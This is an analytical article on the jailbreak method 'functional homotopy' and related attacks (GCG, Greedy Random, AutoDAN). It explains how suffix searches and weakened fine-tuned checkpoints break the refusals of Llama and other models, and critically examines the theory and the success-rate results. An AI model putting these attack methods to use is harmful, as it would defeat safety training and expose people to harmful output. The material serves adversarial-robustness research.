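# Functional Homotopy: A Jailbreak Search Method That Passes Through Weakened Copies of the Target Model

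## Why searching for a jailbreak prompt is hard

Functional homotopy is an optimization method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison introduced it in *Functional Homotopy* (2025). They further train the model under attack, called the target model, until it stops refusing, and save copies along the way. They then search for a jailbreak on one of the weakened copies and carry it back, copy by copy, to the original. The case for this indirect approach rests on the claim that searching for a jailbreak on the original model is hard, both in theory and for the search methods people actually use.

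Companies that release chat models train them to turn down harmful requests. Users found early on that careful wording could get round this training, for instance by asking the model to play a character without restrictions. Writing such prompts by hand takes effort, and the prompts may lose their force when the developer updates the model. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the job. Their attack leaves the user's request as it stands and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that a program keeps adjusting until the model complies. (Tokens are the units of text, often words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes; they come from a fixed vocabulary.)

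### The problem and its loss

Wang and colleagues write the attacker's problem in one line:

minimize fₚ(x) over all allowed token strings x.

Here p stands for the model's parameters, the numbers learned during training, which the attacker holds fixed. The string x is the part of the prompt the attacker controls, up to some maximum length. The loss function fₚ gives a number that falls as the model gets closer to the unwanted behavior.

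What the attacker really wants to know is whether the model has complied, and that is a yes-or-no matter. A search cannot get far on it, because nearly every string gives "no" and one "no" looks like another. As *SmoothLLM* (2023) puts the point formally, the function that decides whether a jailbreak succeeded is not in general differentiable, so attacks optimize a stand-in. The usual stand-in is the probability that the model opens its answer with a chosen compliant phrase, along the lines of "Sure, here is", followed by the request restated. If the phrase consists of tokens t₁ to tₘ, the loss is

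fₚ(x) = −log P(t₁, …, tₘ | request and x),

and the probability of the whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. A phrase with one chance in a thousand has a loss of about 6.9. Raise that to an even chance and the loss drops to 0.69.

Zou and colleagues give two reasons for aiming at the opening of an answer rather than a full answer. A request has many acceptable answers, so fixing one of them would be arbitrary, and the same opening can serve for many requests. They expect that a model that has begun to agree will go on to comply. They also warn against aiming at the first token alone, since a suffix could raise the chance of "Sure" by changing the subject to something harmless. The opening is still an imperfect stand-in for a successful jailbreak, because a model can produce it and then say nothing of substance, and a real jailbreak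 can begin with other words.

A jailbreak search has to choose from a huge, discrete set of strings. Llama-2, one of the models in these experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ different twenty-token suffixes. Changing just one token of a given suffix allows some 640,000 alternatives, and computing the exact loss of each requires a run of the model. The search also can't move gradually from one token to another, as an attack on an image classifier can by making a pixel slightly darker.

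### How three searches choose the next candidate

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, uses calculus to decide which of those alternatives to try. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. The vectors for real prompts contain only ones and zeros, but the model can also compute with fractions, so the loss has a gradient, its rate of change with respect to each entry. A single backward pass through the model therefore scores every token at every position. GCG keeps the tokens with the most negative scores at each position, commonly the best 256, and randomly draws a batch of single-token swaps from them, commonly 512. It runs the model on each resulting prompt, adopts the swap with the lowest actual loss, and repeats.

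Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, trace the idea to HotFlip, which took the single token the gradient ranked best, and to AutoPrompt, which used the gradient to draw up a shortlist. AutoPrompt chooses one position before looking for replacements, whereas GCG considers replacements at all positions. This small change made a large difference. GCG got the model Vicuna to produce an exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt and none for two methods that relax the tokens into continuous quantities. GCG needs the gradient at every step, so it needs the model's parameters.

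Greedy Random (GR) is GCG without the gradient. It picks a position, tries tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and keeps the best. Wang and colleagues built it partly as a control, to see how much the gradient contributes. GR needs only the value of the loss, so the attacker must be able to read the probability the model gives to the target phrase but doesn't need access to the model's internals. Wang and colleagues also measured that a GCG iteration takes 85% more time than a GR iteration.

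*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) searches for prompts that read like ordinary prose, because simple filters can catch the gibberish that GCG tends to produce. It uses a genetic algorithm, which breeds a population of candidates over many generations. A language model creates the first generation by rewording a handwritten jailbreak prompt. AutoDAN scores each prompt by the same kind of loss as GCG and passes the best ones on unchanged. To produce the rest of the next generation, it picks parents at random, favoring those with better scores, exchanges sentences between them, and has a language model reword some of the results. It also scores individual words by the average success of the prompts they appear in, and replaces their near-synonyms with high-scoring words. A simpler version without this word-level step got stuck at a constant loss. AutoDAN needs the model's output probabilities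 but no gradients. It also needs a decent handwritten prompt to start from, which narrows the search greatly and ties it to one family of prompts.

All three methods work by improving the strings they already have, and each can get stuck on a string that no small change improves, even though much better strings exist.

### A hardness theorem

Wang and colleagues prove that the input-generation problem is NP-hard when nothing is assumed about the model's structure. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and most theorists expect that no such algorithm exists.

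The proof translates a known NP-hard problem, 3SAT, into the minimization of a small neural network. In 3SAT one receives a logical formula and has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. The formula is a series of clauses that must all hold, and each clause offers three alternatives, of which at least one must hold. Take

(X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₄),

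where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Let x₁ to x₄ be inputs that equal 1 for true and 0 for false, so that 1 − x₂ stands for "not X₂". Adding up the three alternatives of a clause counts how many of them hold. A function s then clips the count to the range from 0 to 1, and it is easy to build from two ReLUs, the standard components of neural networks that pass positive numbers and replace negative ones by zero: s(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). The network adds the clipped values and changes the sign:

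f(x) = −s(x₁ + 1 − x₂ + x₃) − s(1 − x₁ + x₂ + x₄).

The input (1,0,0,0) makes two alternatives of the first clause true and none of the second, so f = −1 − 0 = −1. The input (1,1,0,0) makes one alternative true in each clause, so f = −1 − 1 = −2 and the input satisfies the formula. Without clipping, both inputs would score −2, because the first input's extra true alternative in the first clause would make up for having none in the second.

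In general, a formula with k clauses has a satisfying assignment exactly when the network's output can reach −k. A method that could always find the minimum of such a network quickly could therefore solve 3SAT quickly. Checking every assignment by hand is feasible for four variables, which allow only 16, but checking them all is impractical for a hundred variables, which allow about 10³⁰.

To apply this to jailbreaks, the proof puts the small network inside a language model, so that its output determines the score of the target phrase's first token while all other scores stay constant. The printed proof has two slips here, both fixable. First, the formal problem is to decide whether, for every threshold a, some input satisfies f(x) ≤ a. This is never true, since f takes only finitely many values. The threshold should instead be given as part of the problem, and the reduction uses a = −k.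 Second, the cross-entropy loss lacks its minus sign. With the sign restored, a higher score for the target token means a lower loss, so the network should feed −f into that score. The loss is then log(1 + C·e^f) for some positive constant C, and it falls whenever f falls. With C = 1, the two inputs above have losses of 0.31 and 0.13, in the same order as their values of f. The first author's dissertation, *Programming Language Principles for AI Systems* (Wang, 2025), reprints the proof with both slips.

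If the usual conjecture holds, the theorem rules out a fast method that works for networks of every possible structure. This is a worst-case result, and its proof deliberately constructs networks that encode logical formulas. Llama-2 was not trained to do that, and the proof does not imply that finding a suffix is hard for it or any other trained model. Nor does the theorem explain why some models are vulnerable to nearly every attack while others resist. An attacker also doesn't need to minimize the loss, only to make it low enough for the model to comply. Wang and colleagues conclude that an efficient method will probably have to exploit some special structure of the problem. They exploit the fact that the loss also depends on the parameters p, which can vary smoothly.

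### Why the gradient is an unreliable guide

GCG already exploits a structure of its own, namely that the loss is differentiable. A gradient gives a linear approximation, a prediction that the loss will go on changing at its present rate however far one moves. Suppose GCG considers replacing token a by token b at some position, and let h be the gradient for that position, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. In one-hot terms the swap subtracts one from entry a and adds one to entry b, so the predicted change in the loss is h_b − h_a. The current token contributes the same h_a to every comparison, and the best prediction belongs to the token with the smallest h_b. That is the token GCG ranks first. Wang and colleagues state this as a proposition: GCG's selection is optimal for the linear approximation. (They write "argmax", the largest entry, where a loss that one wants to lower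 calls for the smallest.)

The token that minimizes the linear approximation can be a bad choice for the true loss. Suppose the loss is (v − 1)² and the current token is at v = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. The three possible replacements are at 0.5, 1 and 3. The linear approximation predicts losses of 0, −1 and −5, so the token at 3 looks best by far. The true losses are 0.25, 0 and 4, so the token at 1 is the best choice. The slope gives the right direction, but the token at 3 is so far past the minimum that its loss is higher than the current token's.

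Attacks on images mostly avoid this trouble because they make only tiny changes, over which almost any smooth function is nearly linear. A token swap can't be that small, because the model turns each token into an embedding, a point in a high-dimensional space, and a swap jumps from one such point to another. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) write out the expansion and find that the neglected part of the loss depends on the length of the jump, which GCG ignores when it ranks candidates.

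### The ranking experiment

Wang and colleagues measured how poorly the gradient guides the search in practice. They took 20 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and chose four random positions in the suffix for each. At each position, they tried every token in the vocabulary (32,000 for three of the models and 128,256 for Llama-3) and recorded the loss. They sorted the tokens by loss to get the true ranking, then compared it with the ranking by gradient and with a random one.

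They compared the lists using rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*. For each depth d, it computes the share of the top d entries that both lists have in common. The score is a weighted average of these shares over all depths, so identical lists score 1. A parameter sets how strongly the top of the list counts.

| Model | Overlap of gradient ranking with true ranking | Overlap of random ranking with true ranking |
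|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.506 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 0.507 | 0.50 |

The gradient does barely better than chance, and *Functional Homotopy* concludes that it offers only marginal help. For contrast, the paper cites a figure above 0.90 for image models. That figure comes from *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with two of the same authors, where each list held 28 candidate changes to an image, not tens of thousands of tokens. The earlier study supports the argument about step size more directly than this comparison does. For faint distortions, gradient-based and true rankings agreed at 0.92 to 0.95. For large changes such as rotating or zooming the image, agreement fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, little better than the 0.518 that random lists of that length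 score, so gradients are a poor guide on images too when the steps are long.

The random scores make the step from these scores to "marginal help" less secure. Two random rankings of n items share, on average, a fraction d/n of their top d. In a 32,000-token list, that fraction is close to zero near the top and reaches one only at the very bottom. A measure that concentrated on the first few dozen places would therefore give random rankings a score near zero. A measure that gives them 0.50 has to average over all depths about equally. The benchmarks in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* fit this reading. Equal weights predict (n + 1)/2n for random lists, which is 0.518 for 28 items and 0.509 for 56, matching the published values to three decimals. Wang and colleagues don't report this weighting. It is inferred from the published numbers, but it is hard to see what else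 would produce them.

If it is right, most of the score reflects how well the gradient sorts thousands of tokens that GCG would never try. GCG draws on the best 256 of 32,000, less than 1% of the list. Imagine a gradient that put the 256 truly best tokens first, in perfect order, and shuffled all the others. It would be a superb guide for GCG, and under equal weighting it would score only about 0.535. Measured scores of 0.503 to 0.507 for the three models with that vocabulary are therefore compatible with a useless shortlist and also with a fairly good one. (Llama-3 is a different case. With its larger vocabulary the same imaginary gradient would score about 0.511, less than the 0.517 actually measured, so some of the signal there must lie further down the list.)

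Evidence about the shortlist itself is mixed. Li, Li and colleagues compared the predicted and true rankings of GCG's top candidates only, using a concordance coefficient on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The coefficient was 0.044. Penalizing tokens far from the current one raised it to 0.285, as one would expect if long jumps make the predictions less accurate. The gradient therefore hardly distinguishes good candidates from bad ones within the shortlist. The comparison doesn't show whether the shortlist as a whole is better than a random handful of tokens, which is the question that matters when comparing GCG with GR.

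Some evidence suggests that the gradient does help GCG choose swaps. Li, Hao and colleagues tracked GCG over 1,000 iterations and found that the most successful swaps usually replaced tokens whose own gradient entry was positive, meaning that they raise the loss according to the linear approximation. Restricting the search to those positions, and changing several of them at once, made the attack up to 1.5 times as fast. In Wang and colleagues' own attacks, GCG also succeeded more often than GR on Llama-2 and Llama-3 after the same number of iterations, which would be odd if its shortlist were no better than a random draw.

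## How functional homotopy works

Functional homotopy adapts an old strategy for hard optimization problems: solve an easy problem first, then gradually change it into the hard one, updating the solution along the way. Here the easy problem is to jailbreak a weakened copy of the target model that almost never refuses.

### Homotopy optimization

A homotopy is a continuous change of one function into another. Dunlavy and O'Leary (2005), in *Homotopy Optimization Methods for Global Optimization*, set out the basic procedure for minimizing a difficult function f. One picks an easy function g, whose lowest point one already knows or can quickly find, and blends the two, for instance like this:

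h(x, λ) = (1 − λ)·g(x) + λ·f(x).

The blend is g at λ = 0 and f at λ = 1. The method raises λ in steps. At each step it runs a local search that moves downhill from the previous step's solution, which is called a warm start. If the steps are small, the previous solution should be nearly right for the new problem, so the search should be short.

Wang and colleagues point to interior-point methods, a standard tool for problems with constraints, as the familiar case. Suppose we want the smallest x that is at least 1. An interior-point method replaces the constraint with a penalty that grows without limit as x approaches 1, and minimizes

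x − μ·log(x − 1),

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at x = 1 + μ. For μ = 1 that gives 2, for μ = 0.5 it gives 1.5, and as μ shrinks toward zero the solution slides to 1, the right answer. Here we know exactly how far the solution moves at each step, because it moves by as much as μ does.

The function f often has many valleys, and the procedure can then end in the wrong one. Dunlavy and O'Leary guarantee only that it reaches a local minimum, a point that no small move improves. They tested the method on five standard problems where an ordinary local search had missed the lowest point. The basic procedure found the lowest point in one of the five. They then kept several candidates at every step and also searched from random perturbations of each. This version found the lowest point in all five, although on one problem it did so reliably only with much larger perturbations.

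Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, study a homotopy that starts with a blurred version of f and reduces the blur step by step. Blurring averages each value with those around it, which removes the small valleys. They note that a continuous path of solutions may not exist or be unique, though a condition on the function's second derivatives guarantees both. Assuming a path exists, they prove an upper limit on the final value of f that depends on how complicated f is. *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (2015) proves that a method of this kind reaches a global optimum, but only for a specified family of functions.

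### The parameters as a second variable

To use this strategy on jailbreaks, one needs an easier problem that turns continuously into the original one. Wang and colleagues get it from the model's parameters, by writing the loss fₚ(x) as a function of both the parameters p and the string x:

F(p, x) = fₚ(x).

They call this lifting the objective. The numbers are the same as before, but p is now something the attacker can vary.

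The losses can be pictured as a table with a row for every setting of the parameters and a column for every string. The target model is one row, and the attacker wants a column with a low loss in that row. Moving along a row is hard because strings are discrete and each move is a jump. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, makes it easy to move up or down a column, because parameters are continuous.

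Training and attacking lower the same function, but training changes p for a fixed x, while attacking changes x for a fixed p. Wang and colleagues call this "functional duality". In optimization, duality often refers to a pair of problems in which solving one puts a bound on the other, but functional duality does not imply such a bound.

Changing p supplies the easy end of a homotopy, but it can't solve the attacker's problem by itself because the changed model isn't the one under attack. Wang and colleagues describe the idea as adversarial training in reverse. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks and train the model to withstand them, whereas here the attacker trains the resistance away and then uses the intermediate models to find an attack on the original.

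### The algorithm

The attacker first picks a starting string and fine-tunes the target model (trains it further) to lower the loss for this string. Training stops once the loss is at or below a, the threshold for success. The attacker saves the parameters after every update, which gives a chain of checkpoints p₀, p₁, …, pₜ, where p₀ is the target model and pₜ is the weakest copy, on which the starting string already succeeds.

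The search then runs through the chain in the opposite direction. It starts on pₜ₋₁ with the string that succeeded on pₜ and improves it by replacing tokens at random until the loss passes the threshold. The improved string becomes the starting point on pₜ₋₂, and so on until the search reaches p₀. A string that succeeds on p₀ jailbreaks the target model. The search at each checkpoint uses the Greedy Random method, so Wang and colleagues call the combination FH-GR.

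The algorithm does not guarantee that the search will bring the loss below the threshold at any given checkpoint. In its formal statement, each round only "ideally concludes" below it. In the experiments, the loss guided the choice of tokens, but a second language model determined success by reading the answer and judging whether the target model had really complied.

### One fine-tuning run and fewer stops

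The algorithm, if followed literally, would need a separate fine-tuning run for every request, then a search on each of several hundred checkpoints. Wang and colleagues reduce both the fine-tuning and the searching.

The researchers fine-tune each model once for all the requests in their test set and use the same chain of checkpoints for every request. To keep the checkpoints small, they use Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a compact correction to them. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, for example, holds a million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, say 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000, which hold 8,000 numbers in total. Each checkpoint contains only the thin matrices, so the attacker stores the full model once.

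The formal algorithm guarantees that the starting string for a request succeeds on the weakest copy. Sharing one training run across requests removes that guarantee, because the training does not target any single request. Wang and colleagues instead chose the length of training by trial and error, so that the weakest copy was compliant enough to need no search.

The other way to reduce the work is to skip most of the checkpoints, using a procedure called binary search. With 500 checkpoints, the search starts at number 250, halfway between the weakest copy and the target. If it succeeds there within a set number of iterations, it keeps the new string and moves to number 125, halfway from 250 to the target. If it fails at 125, it discards the string from that attempt, returns to the one that succeeded at 250, and tries a weaker model, number 187, halfway between 125 and 250. If it succeeds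 at 187, it moves to number 93, halfway from 187 to the target.

The checkpoint at 93 is stronger than the one at 125, where the search has just failed. An ordinary binary search would never try it, because it treats each failure as final and narrows the range accordingly. Here the attacker comes back with a better string, so an earlier failure is only weak evidence that a new attempt will fail. The procedure is closer to a rule for choosing step length, with larger steps after a success and smaller ones after a failure. If every attempt succeeds, nine searches are enough, at checkpoints 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0.

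The search may eventually fail on the checkpoint right next to the last one it solved, with no intermediate model left to try. It then keeps its string and continues on the same checkpoint, up to an overall limit.

Wang and colleagues don't count the iterations spent on strings they discard. Their iteration totals for functional homotopy therefore understate the work, and a comparison with GCG or GR at "the same number of iterations" somewhat favors the new method.

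### A three-bit example

A toy problem shows how searching on easier models first can help. The strings are three bits long, and the search succeeds when it reaches a loss of 1 or less. At each step, the search checks all three single-bit flips and makes the one that lowers the loss most, if any does. The three models are a weakest copy, a middle one and the target. The table also gives an alternative version of the middle model, which is used below.

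| String | Weakest copy | Middle model | Alternative middle model | Target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | not needed | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 001 | not needed | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 110 | not needed | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 111 | not needed | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 010, 011, 101 | not needed | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Searching the target model directly from 000 makes no progress. The loss there is 3, and the three neighbors 100, 010 and 001 have losses of 4, 5 and 5. 111 is a solution, but every path to it from 000 begins with a step that raises the loss.

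Functional homotopy starts on the weakest copy, where 000 succeeds at once. On the middle model, 000 has a loss of 2, and flipping the first bit gives 100, which succeeds with a loss of 1. The search then continues from 100 on the target model. Flipping the first bit raises the target's loss from 3 to 4, but the search has already made that flip on the middle model, where it lowered the loss. From 100, the best flip gives 110 with a loss of 2, and the next gives 111 with a loss of 0.

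The search succeeds partly because it looks at every flip. Greedy Random tries one position at a time. Starting from 100 on the target model, it might try the first bit before the second, accept 000 because 3 is less than 4, and get stuck there, as the direct search did. In this example it would reach 111 half the time, which is still better than starting from 000 and never reaching it.

With the alternative middle model, which favors 001 instead of 100, the search again begins at 000 but finds its success on the middle model at 001. On the target model, 001 has a loss of 5. Its neighbors 101 and 011 have the same loss, and its third neighbor, 000, has a loss of 3. The search therefore returns to 000 and stays there, ending where it started even though it solved both easier problems.

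### Do neighboring checkpoints have nearby solutions?

Wang and colleagues expect the good case to be typical. They argue that neighboring checkpoints differ by a single gradient update, so the sets of strings that succeed on them should be very similar, and a short search should lead from a string in one set to a string in the other. The method depends on this assumption. Wang's dissertation repeats the argument, but neither it nor the paper proves the assumption.

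The three-bit example suggests that the assumption should be worded more carefully. The strings 100 and 001 are both two flips away from the solution, 111. From 100, the losses along the way are 4, 2 and 0, so a greedy search can follow them. From 001, both routes pass through a string with a loss of 5, which is no improvement. So a solution must be within a few token changes, and there must be a way to make those changes that lowers the loss at every step. Dunlavy and O'Leary define a minimum's basin of attraction as the set of starting points from which a local search reaches that minimum. Their convergence result assumes steps small enough to keep a point inside the right basin once it is there.

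Mathematics gives this hope some support in continuous problems. Dunlavy and O'Leary invoke the implicit function theorem, which under suitable conditions places the minimum on a unique curve of minima as λ changes, so a small enough change in λ moves the minimum only a little. Mobahi and Fisher mention a condition on second derivatives that plays a similar role. Neither has a counterpart for token strings, because a function of token strings has no second derivatives and a string can't change by an arbitrarily small amount.

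Wang and colleagues define a homotopy as a function that is continuous in both the string and the homotopy parameter. But every function on a discrete space is continuous, even if its values change sharply from one string to the next. Requiring continuity in the string therefore doesn't limit how much the loss can vary between strings, and only continuity in p matters.

Continuity in p means that a small change in the parameters changes the loss of any one string only slightly, so a suffix that succeeded on one checkpoint starts out close to succeeding on the next. But a suffix that is close to succeeding can still be far from any suffix that does succeed. Let s run from 0 at the weak end of a chain to 1 at the target. Suppose that the string 000 has a loss of 2s, that 111 has a loss of 2 − 2s, and that every other string has a loss of 5. At s = 0.49, the losses of 000 and 111 are 0.98 and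 1.02, so only 000 succeeds. At s = 0.51, the losses are swapped and only 111 succeeds. Each loss has changed by just 0.04, but the successful string is now three flips away, and every one-flip change to 000 raises the loss to 5. Using more checkpoints would not help, because the solution would still change by three flips however finely the chain is divided.

The paper doesn't prove a bound on how many tokens must change between one checkpoint and the next. The search in the experiments also takes much longer steps than the argument allows for. Its first move, from the weakest copy to the middle of the chain, spans hundreds of checkpoints. (Wang and colleagues give the number of saved checkpoints as 500 in one place and 768 in another.) The similarity of models one update apart can't fully explain why such a move succeeds. Suffixes must also remain useful across hundreds of checkpoints, and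 only experiments can establish whether and when they do.

Work on other homotopies suggests that starting from a function similar to the target does not always help. Dunlavy and O'Leary tried to minimize sin(x) + sin(Nx), a slow wave with N fast ripples on it, starting from either −sin(x) + sin(Nx), which has the same ripples, or a plain bowl. With few ripples the two did about equally well, but as N grew the bowl did clearly better. The rippled starting function's resemblance to the target did not help because their lowest points are far apart, with many small valleys in between. A slightly fine-tuned language model also resembles the original in nearly everything it does, but that resemblance does not establish where its jailbreaks lie.

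Dunlavy and O'Leary's remedy was to carry several candidates and perturb them, while functional homotopy carries a single string. After a failure, it returns to a weaker checkpoint and searches again with new random draws, which may lead to a different solution. This would not help in the failed three-bit example, because 001 is the only success on the alternative middle model. A perturbation that flipped two bits at once, however, could turn 001 into 111.

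### What to train the weakened model on

*Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) points out that there are infinitely many easy functions to start from and infinitely many ways to change each into the hard one. The quality of the result depends critically on the choice. In functional homotopy, the attacker makes this choice by selecting the text to fine-tune the model on.

The theory suggests training the model to begin its answer with the compliant opening phrase that the search also aims for, so that training and attacking lower the same function F. When Wang and colleagues did this, the model often overfitted. It learned to produce the phrase and restate the request, but gave no real answer. The judge rejected such replies, so a checkpoint could have a very low loss and still not count as broken.

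The loss is a proxy for compliance, and changing the parameters makes it less reliable than changing the prompt does, because training can lower the loss just by teaching the model to recite one sentence.

Wang and colleagues also tried broader red-teaming data, which records people's attempts to get harmful output from a language model. This reduced the overfitting, but the checkpoints close to the target model were then consistently harder to attack. In the dissertation, Wang names the opening phrase as the method's fine-tuning target and mentions the broader data as a way to reduce overfitting.

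Broader data also means that training and the search lower different functions, so the checkpoints no longer come from descending F. The models still weaken gradually, which may be all the method needs in practice, but there is no longer a formal guarantee that the starting string succeeds on the weakest model.

A homotopy is meant to divide a hard problem into manageable pieces, so it achieves less if most of the difficulty remains in the last few, near the target. Lin, Yang and colleagues warn in *Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization* that the approach can be very sensitive to how the steps are spaced and may end in a poor solution. The halving rule happens to suit this situation because its steps shrink as it nears the target. If every step succeeds, the first covers 250 checkpoints and the last covers one.

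## What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested functional homotopy against GCG, GR and AutoDAN on four open models. On Llama-2 and Llama-3, the two most resistant to jailbreaks, it succeeded more often than any of the other three methods, and it jailbroke Llama-2 on 199 of 200 requests. Part of this lead may come from how the researchers counted iterations. Their tests also only partly support the idea that solutions carry over from one checkpoint to the next.

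The researchers drew 100 requests at random from AdvBench and 100 from HarmBench, a benchmark for comparing attacks. The targets were Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and Vicuna-v1.5 7B, small models from 2023 and 2024 ("7B" means seven billion parameters). HarmBench's judge, a version of Llama-2 13B, classified the replies. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the 200 requests for which the judge classified the target as having actually complied.

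Each search could run for 1,000 iterations. On Mistral and Vicuna the researchers stopped at 500, because by then nearly every attack had succeeded.

| ASR in percent | FH-GR | GCG | GR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 500 iterations | 86.5 | 53.5 | 28.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama-2, 1,000 iterations | 99.5 | 63.5 | 37.5 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3, 500 iterations | 46.0 | 44.5 | 33.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3, 1,000 iterations | 76.5 | 59.0 | 47.0 | 19.5 |
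| Mistral, 500 iterations | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Vicuna, 500 iterations | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.0 |

Mistral and Vicuna give way to everything, so their success rates can't separate the methods. The comparison rests on the two Llama models.

The abstract claims an improvement of 20% to 30% over existing methods on safe models such as these. GCG is the best or joint best of the direct searches in each case. FH-GR leads it by 17.5 percentage points on Llama-3 and 36 on Llama-2 at 1,000 iterations, and by 1.5 and 33 at 500. All four figures fall outside the claimed range. The 1.5-point lead is a difference of three requests, which chance could easily produce, because a rate near 50% on 200 requests has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The 17.5-point lead is a difference of 35 requests, too many for chance to be a likely explanation.

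The comparison with GR better isolates the method's effect, because FH-GR uses the same random search and adds only the path through the weakened copies. At 1,000 iterations, the path added 29.5 points on Llama-3 and 62 on Llama-2.

On Llama-3, most of FH-GR's advantage over GCG appeared late. GCG solved 89 requests in its first 500 iterations and 29 in the next 500, while FH-GR solved 92 and then 61. A direct search solves the easy requests quickly and then stalls on the hard ones. FH-GR has to go through the weakened copies even when a request is easy, so Wang and colleagues describe its progress as more uniform across requests. It was still solving new requests when the test ended, so its 76.5% success rate on Llama-3 might have risen with more iterations.

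AutoDAN did about as well as GCG on Llama-2 but far worse on Llama-3. The researchers attribute this to its prompts, which are all derived from one family of handwritten jailbreaks. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by starting AutoDAN from other prompts. They conclude that a fair test of a model's robustness needs a diverse set of attacks.

### Gradient against random search at equal time

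A GCG iteration takes 85% longer than a GR iteration, so 500 GCG iterations take about as long as 925 GR iterations. The fair comparison is therefore GCG at 500 iterations with GR at 1,000, which gives GR slightly more time.

On Llama-2, GCG still does clearly better, at 53.5% to 37.5%. On Llama-3 the two are about level, at 44.5% and 47.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that spending the time on extra random iterations may work better than computing gradients, and Wang's dissertation says that extra iterations can offset the gradient's small advantage. The Llama-3 results support this, but the Llama-2 results don't. So the gradient can be worth computing, even though its ranking of the whole vocabulary matched the true ranking barely better than chance.

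FH-GR's lead over GCG is also wider when the two are compared by running time instead of iterations. If loading the checkpoints takes little time, 1,000 iterations of FH-GR take about as long as 540 of GCG. By its 500th iteration, GCG had reached a success rate of 53.5% on Llama-2 and 44.5% on Llama-3, compared with 99.5% and 76.5% for FH-GR by its 1,000th.

### The iterations nobody counted

This calculation leaves out the iterations FH-GR uses in failed searches at the checkpoints, because the researchers don't count them. Failed searches use the most iterations, since each one runs until it reaches its limit. Wang and colleagues don't report that limit or how often the search failed, so readers can't calculate the true total from the paper.

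GR's rate of improvement gives a rough estimate of how many discarded iterations it would take to explain the results. GR gained 9.5 points on Llama-2 between its 500th and 1,000th iterations. At that pace it would need about 3,300 more iterations to match FH-GR. On Llama-3 it gained 13.5 points and would need about 1,100 more. Both estimates are probably low, because the remaining requests are harder and the pace should slow. To explain the gap on Llama-2, FH-GR would have to discard more than three iterations for every one it counts, which seems unlikely. On Llama-3 roughly one for every one counted would be enough, which is harder to rule out.

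The limit of 1,000 is also low for a random search. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion that combined up to 10,000 random iterations with other techniques. Running GR for a few thousand iterations, and counting every FH-GR iteration, would show how much of FH-GR's advantage on Llama-3 is real.

### The path combined with other searches

Wang and colleagues reported the same main success rates in the first version of their paper, in October 2024. For the conference version, they also tested GCG and AutoDAN in place of Greedy Random at each checkpoint, running each combination for 1,000 iterations.

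| ASR in percent | Llama-2, search alone | Llama-2, with the path | Llama-3, search alone | Llama-3, with the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR | 37.5 | 99.5 | 47.0 | 76.5 |
| GCG | 69.5 | 99.0 | 59.0 | 77.5 |
| AutoDAN | 61.5 | 68.5 | 19.5 | 14.5 |

The path raises GCG's success rate by 29.5 percentage points on Llama-2 and 18.5 on Llama-3. GR gains more, but its success rates without the path are much lower than GCG's on both models. With the path, the number of requests on which the two methods succeed differs by one on Llama-2 and two on Llama-3. The gradient seems to add nothing once the search has good starting points, so an attacker who already has the checkpoints may as well use random search, which takes less compute.

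AutoDAN gains 7 points on Llama-2 and loses 5 on Llama-3, and with 200 requests neither change is clearly more than noise. Wang leaves this table out of the dissertation but writes that the ablations show that the path complements both token-level and prompt-level searches. The figures support this only for token-level searches. AutoDAN may benefit less because it exchanges and rewords whole sentences, which could quickly remove whatever was useful in the string it inherited. It also starts from prompts that people wrote to work on safety-trained models, so it may have less to gain from an easier start.

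GCG alone has a success rate of 69.5% on Llama-2 in this table but 63.5% in the main results, a difference of 12 requests that the researchers don't explain. GCG draws its candidates at random, so a second run could give a different rate, but the other baselines have identical results in both tables. The rate is also 63.5% in the first version of the paper and in the dissertation. If 69.5% is right, FH-GR's lead over GCG on Llama-2 is 30 points, the top of the range in the abstract, instead of 36.

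### Do solutions carry over from copy to copy?

The success rates show that the path helps, but they do not confirm the proposed reason, which is that a string that succeeds on one checkpoint lies close to one that succeeds on the next. To examine this, Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on "hard" requests, where GCG had failed and FH-GR had succeeded.

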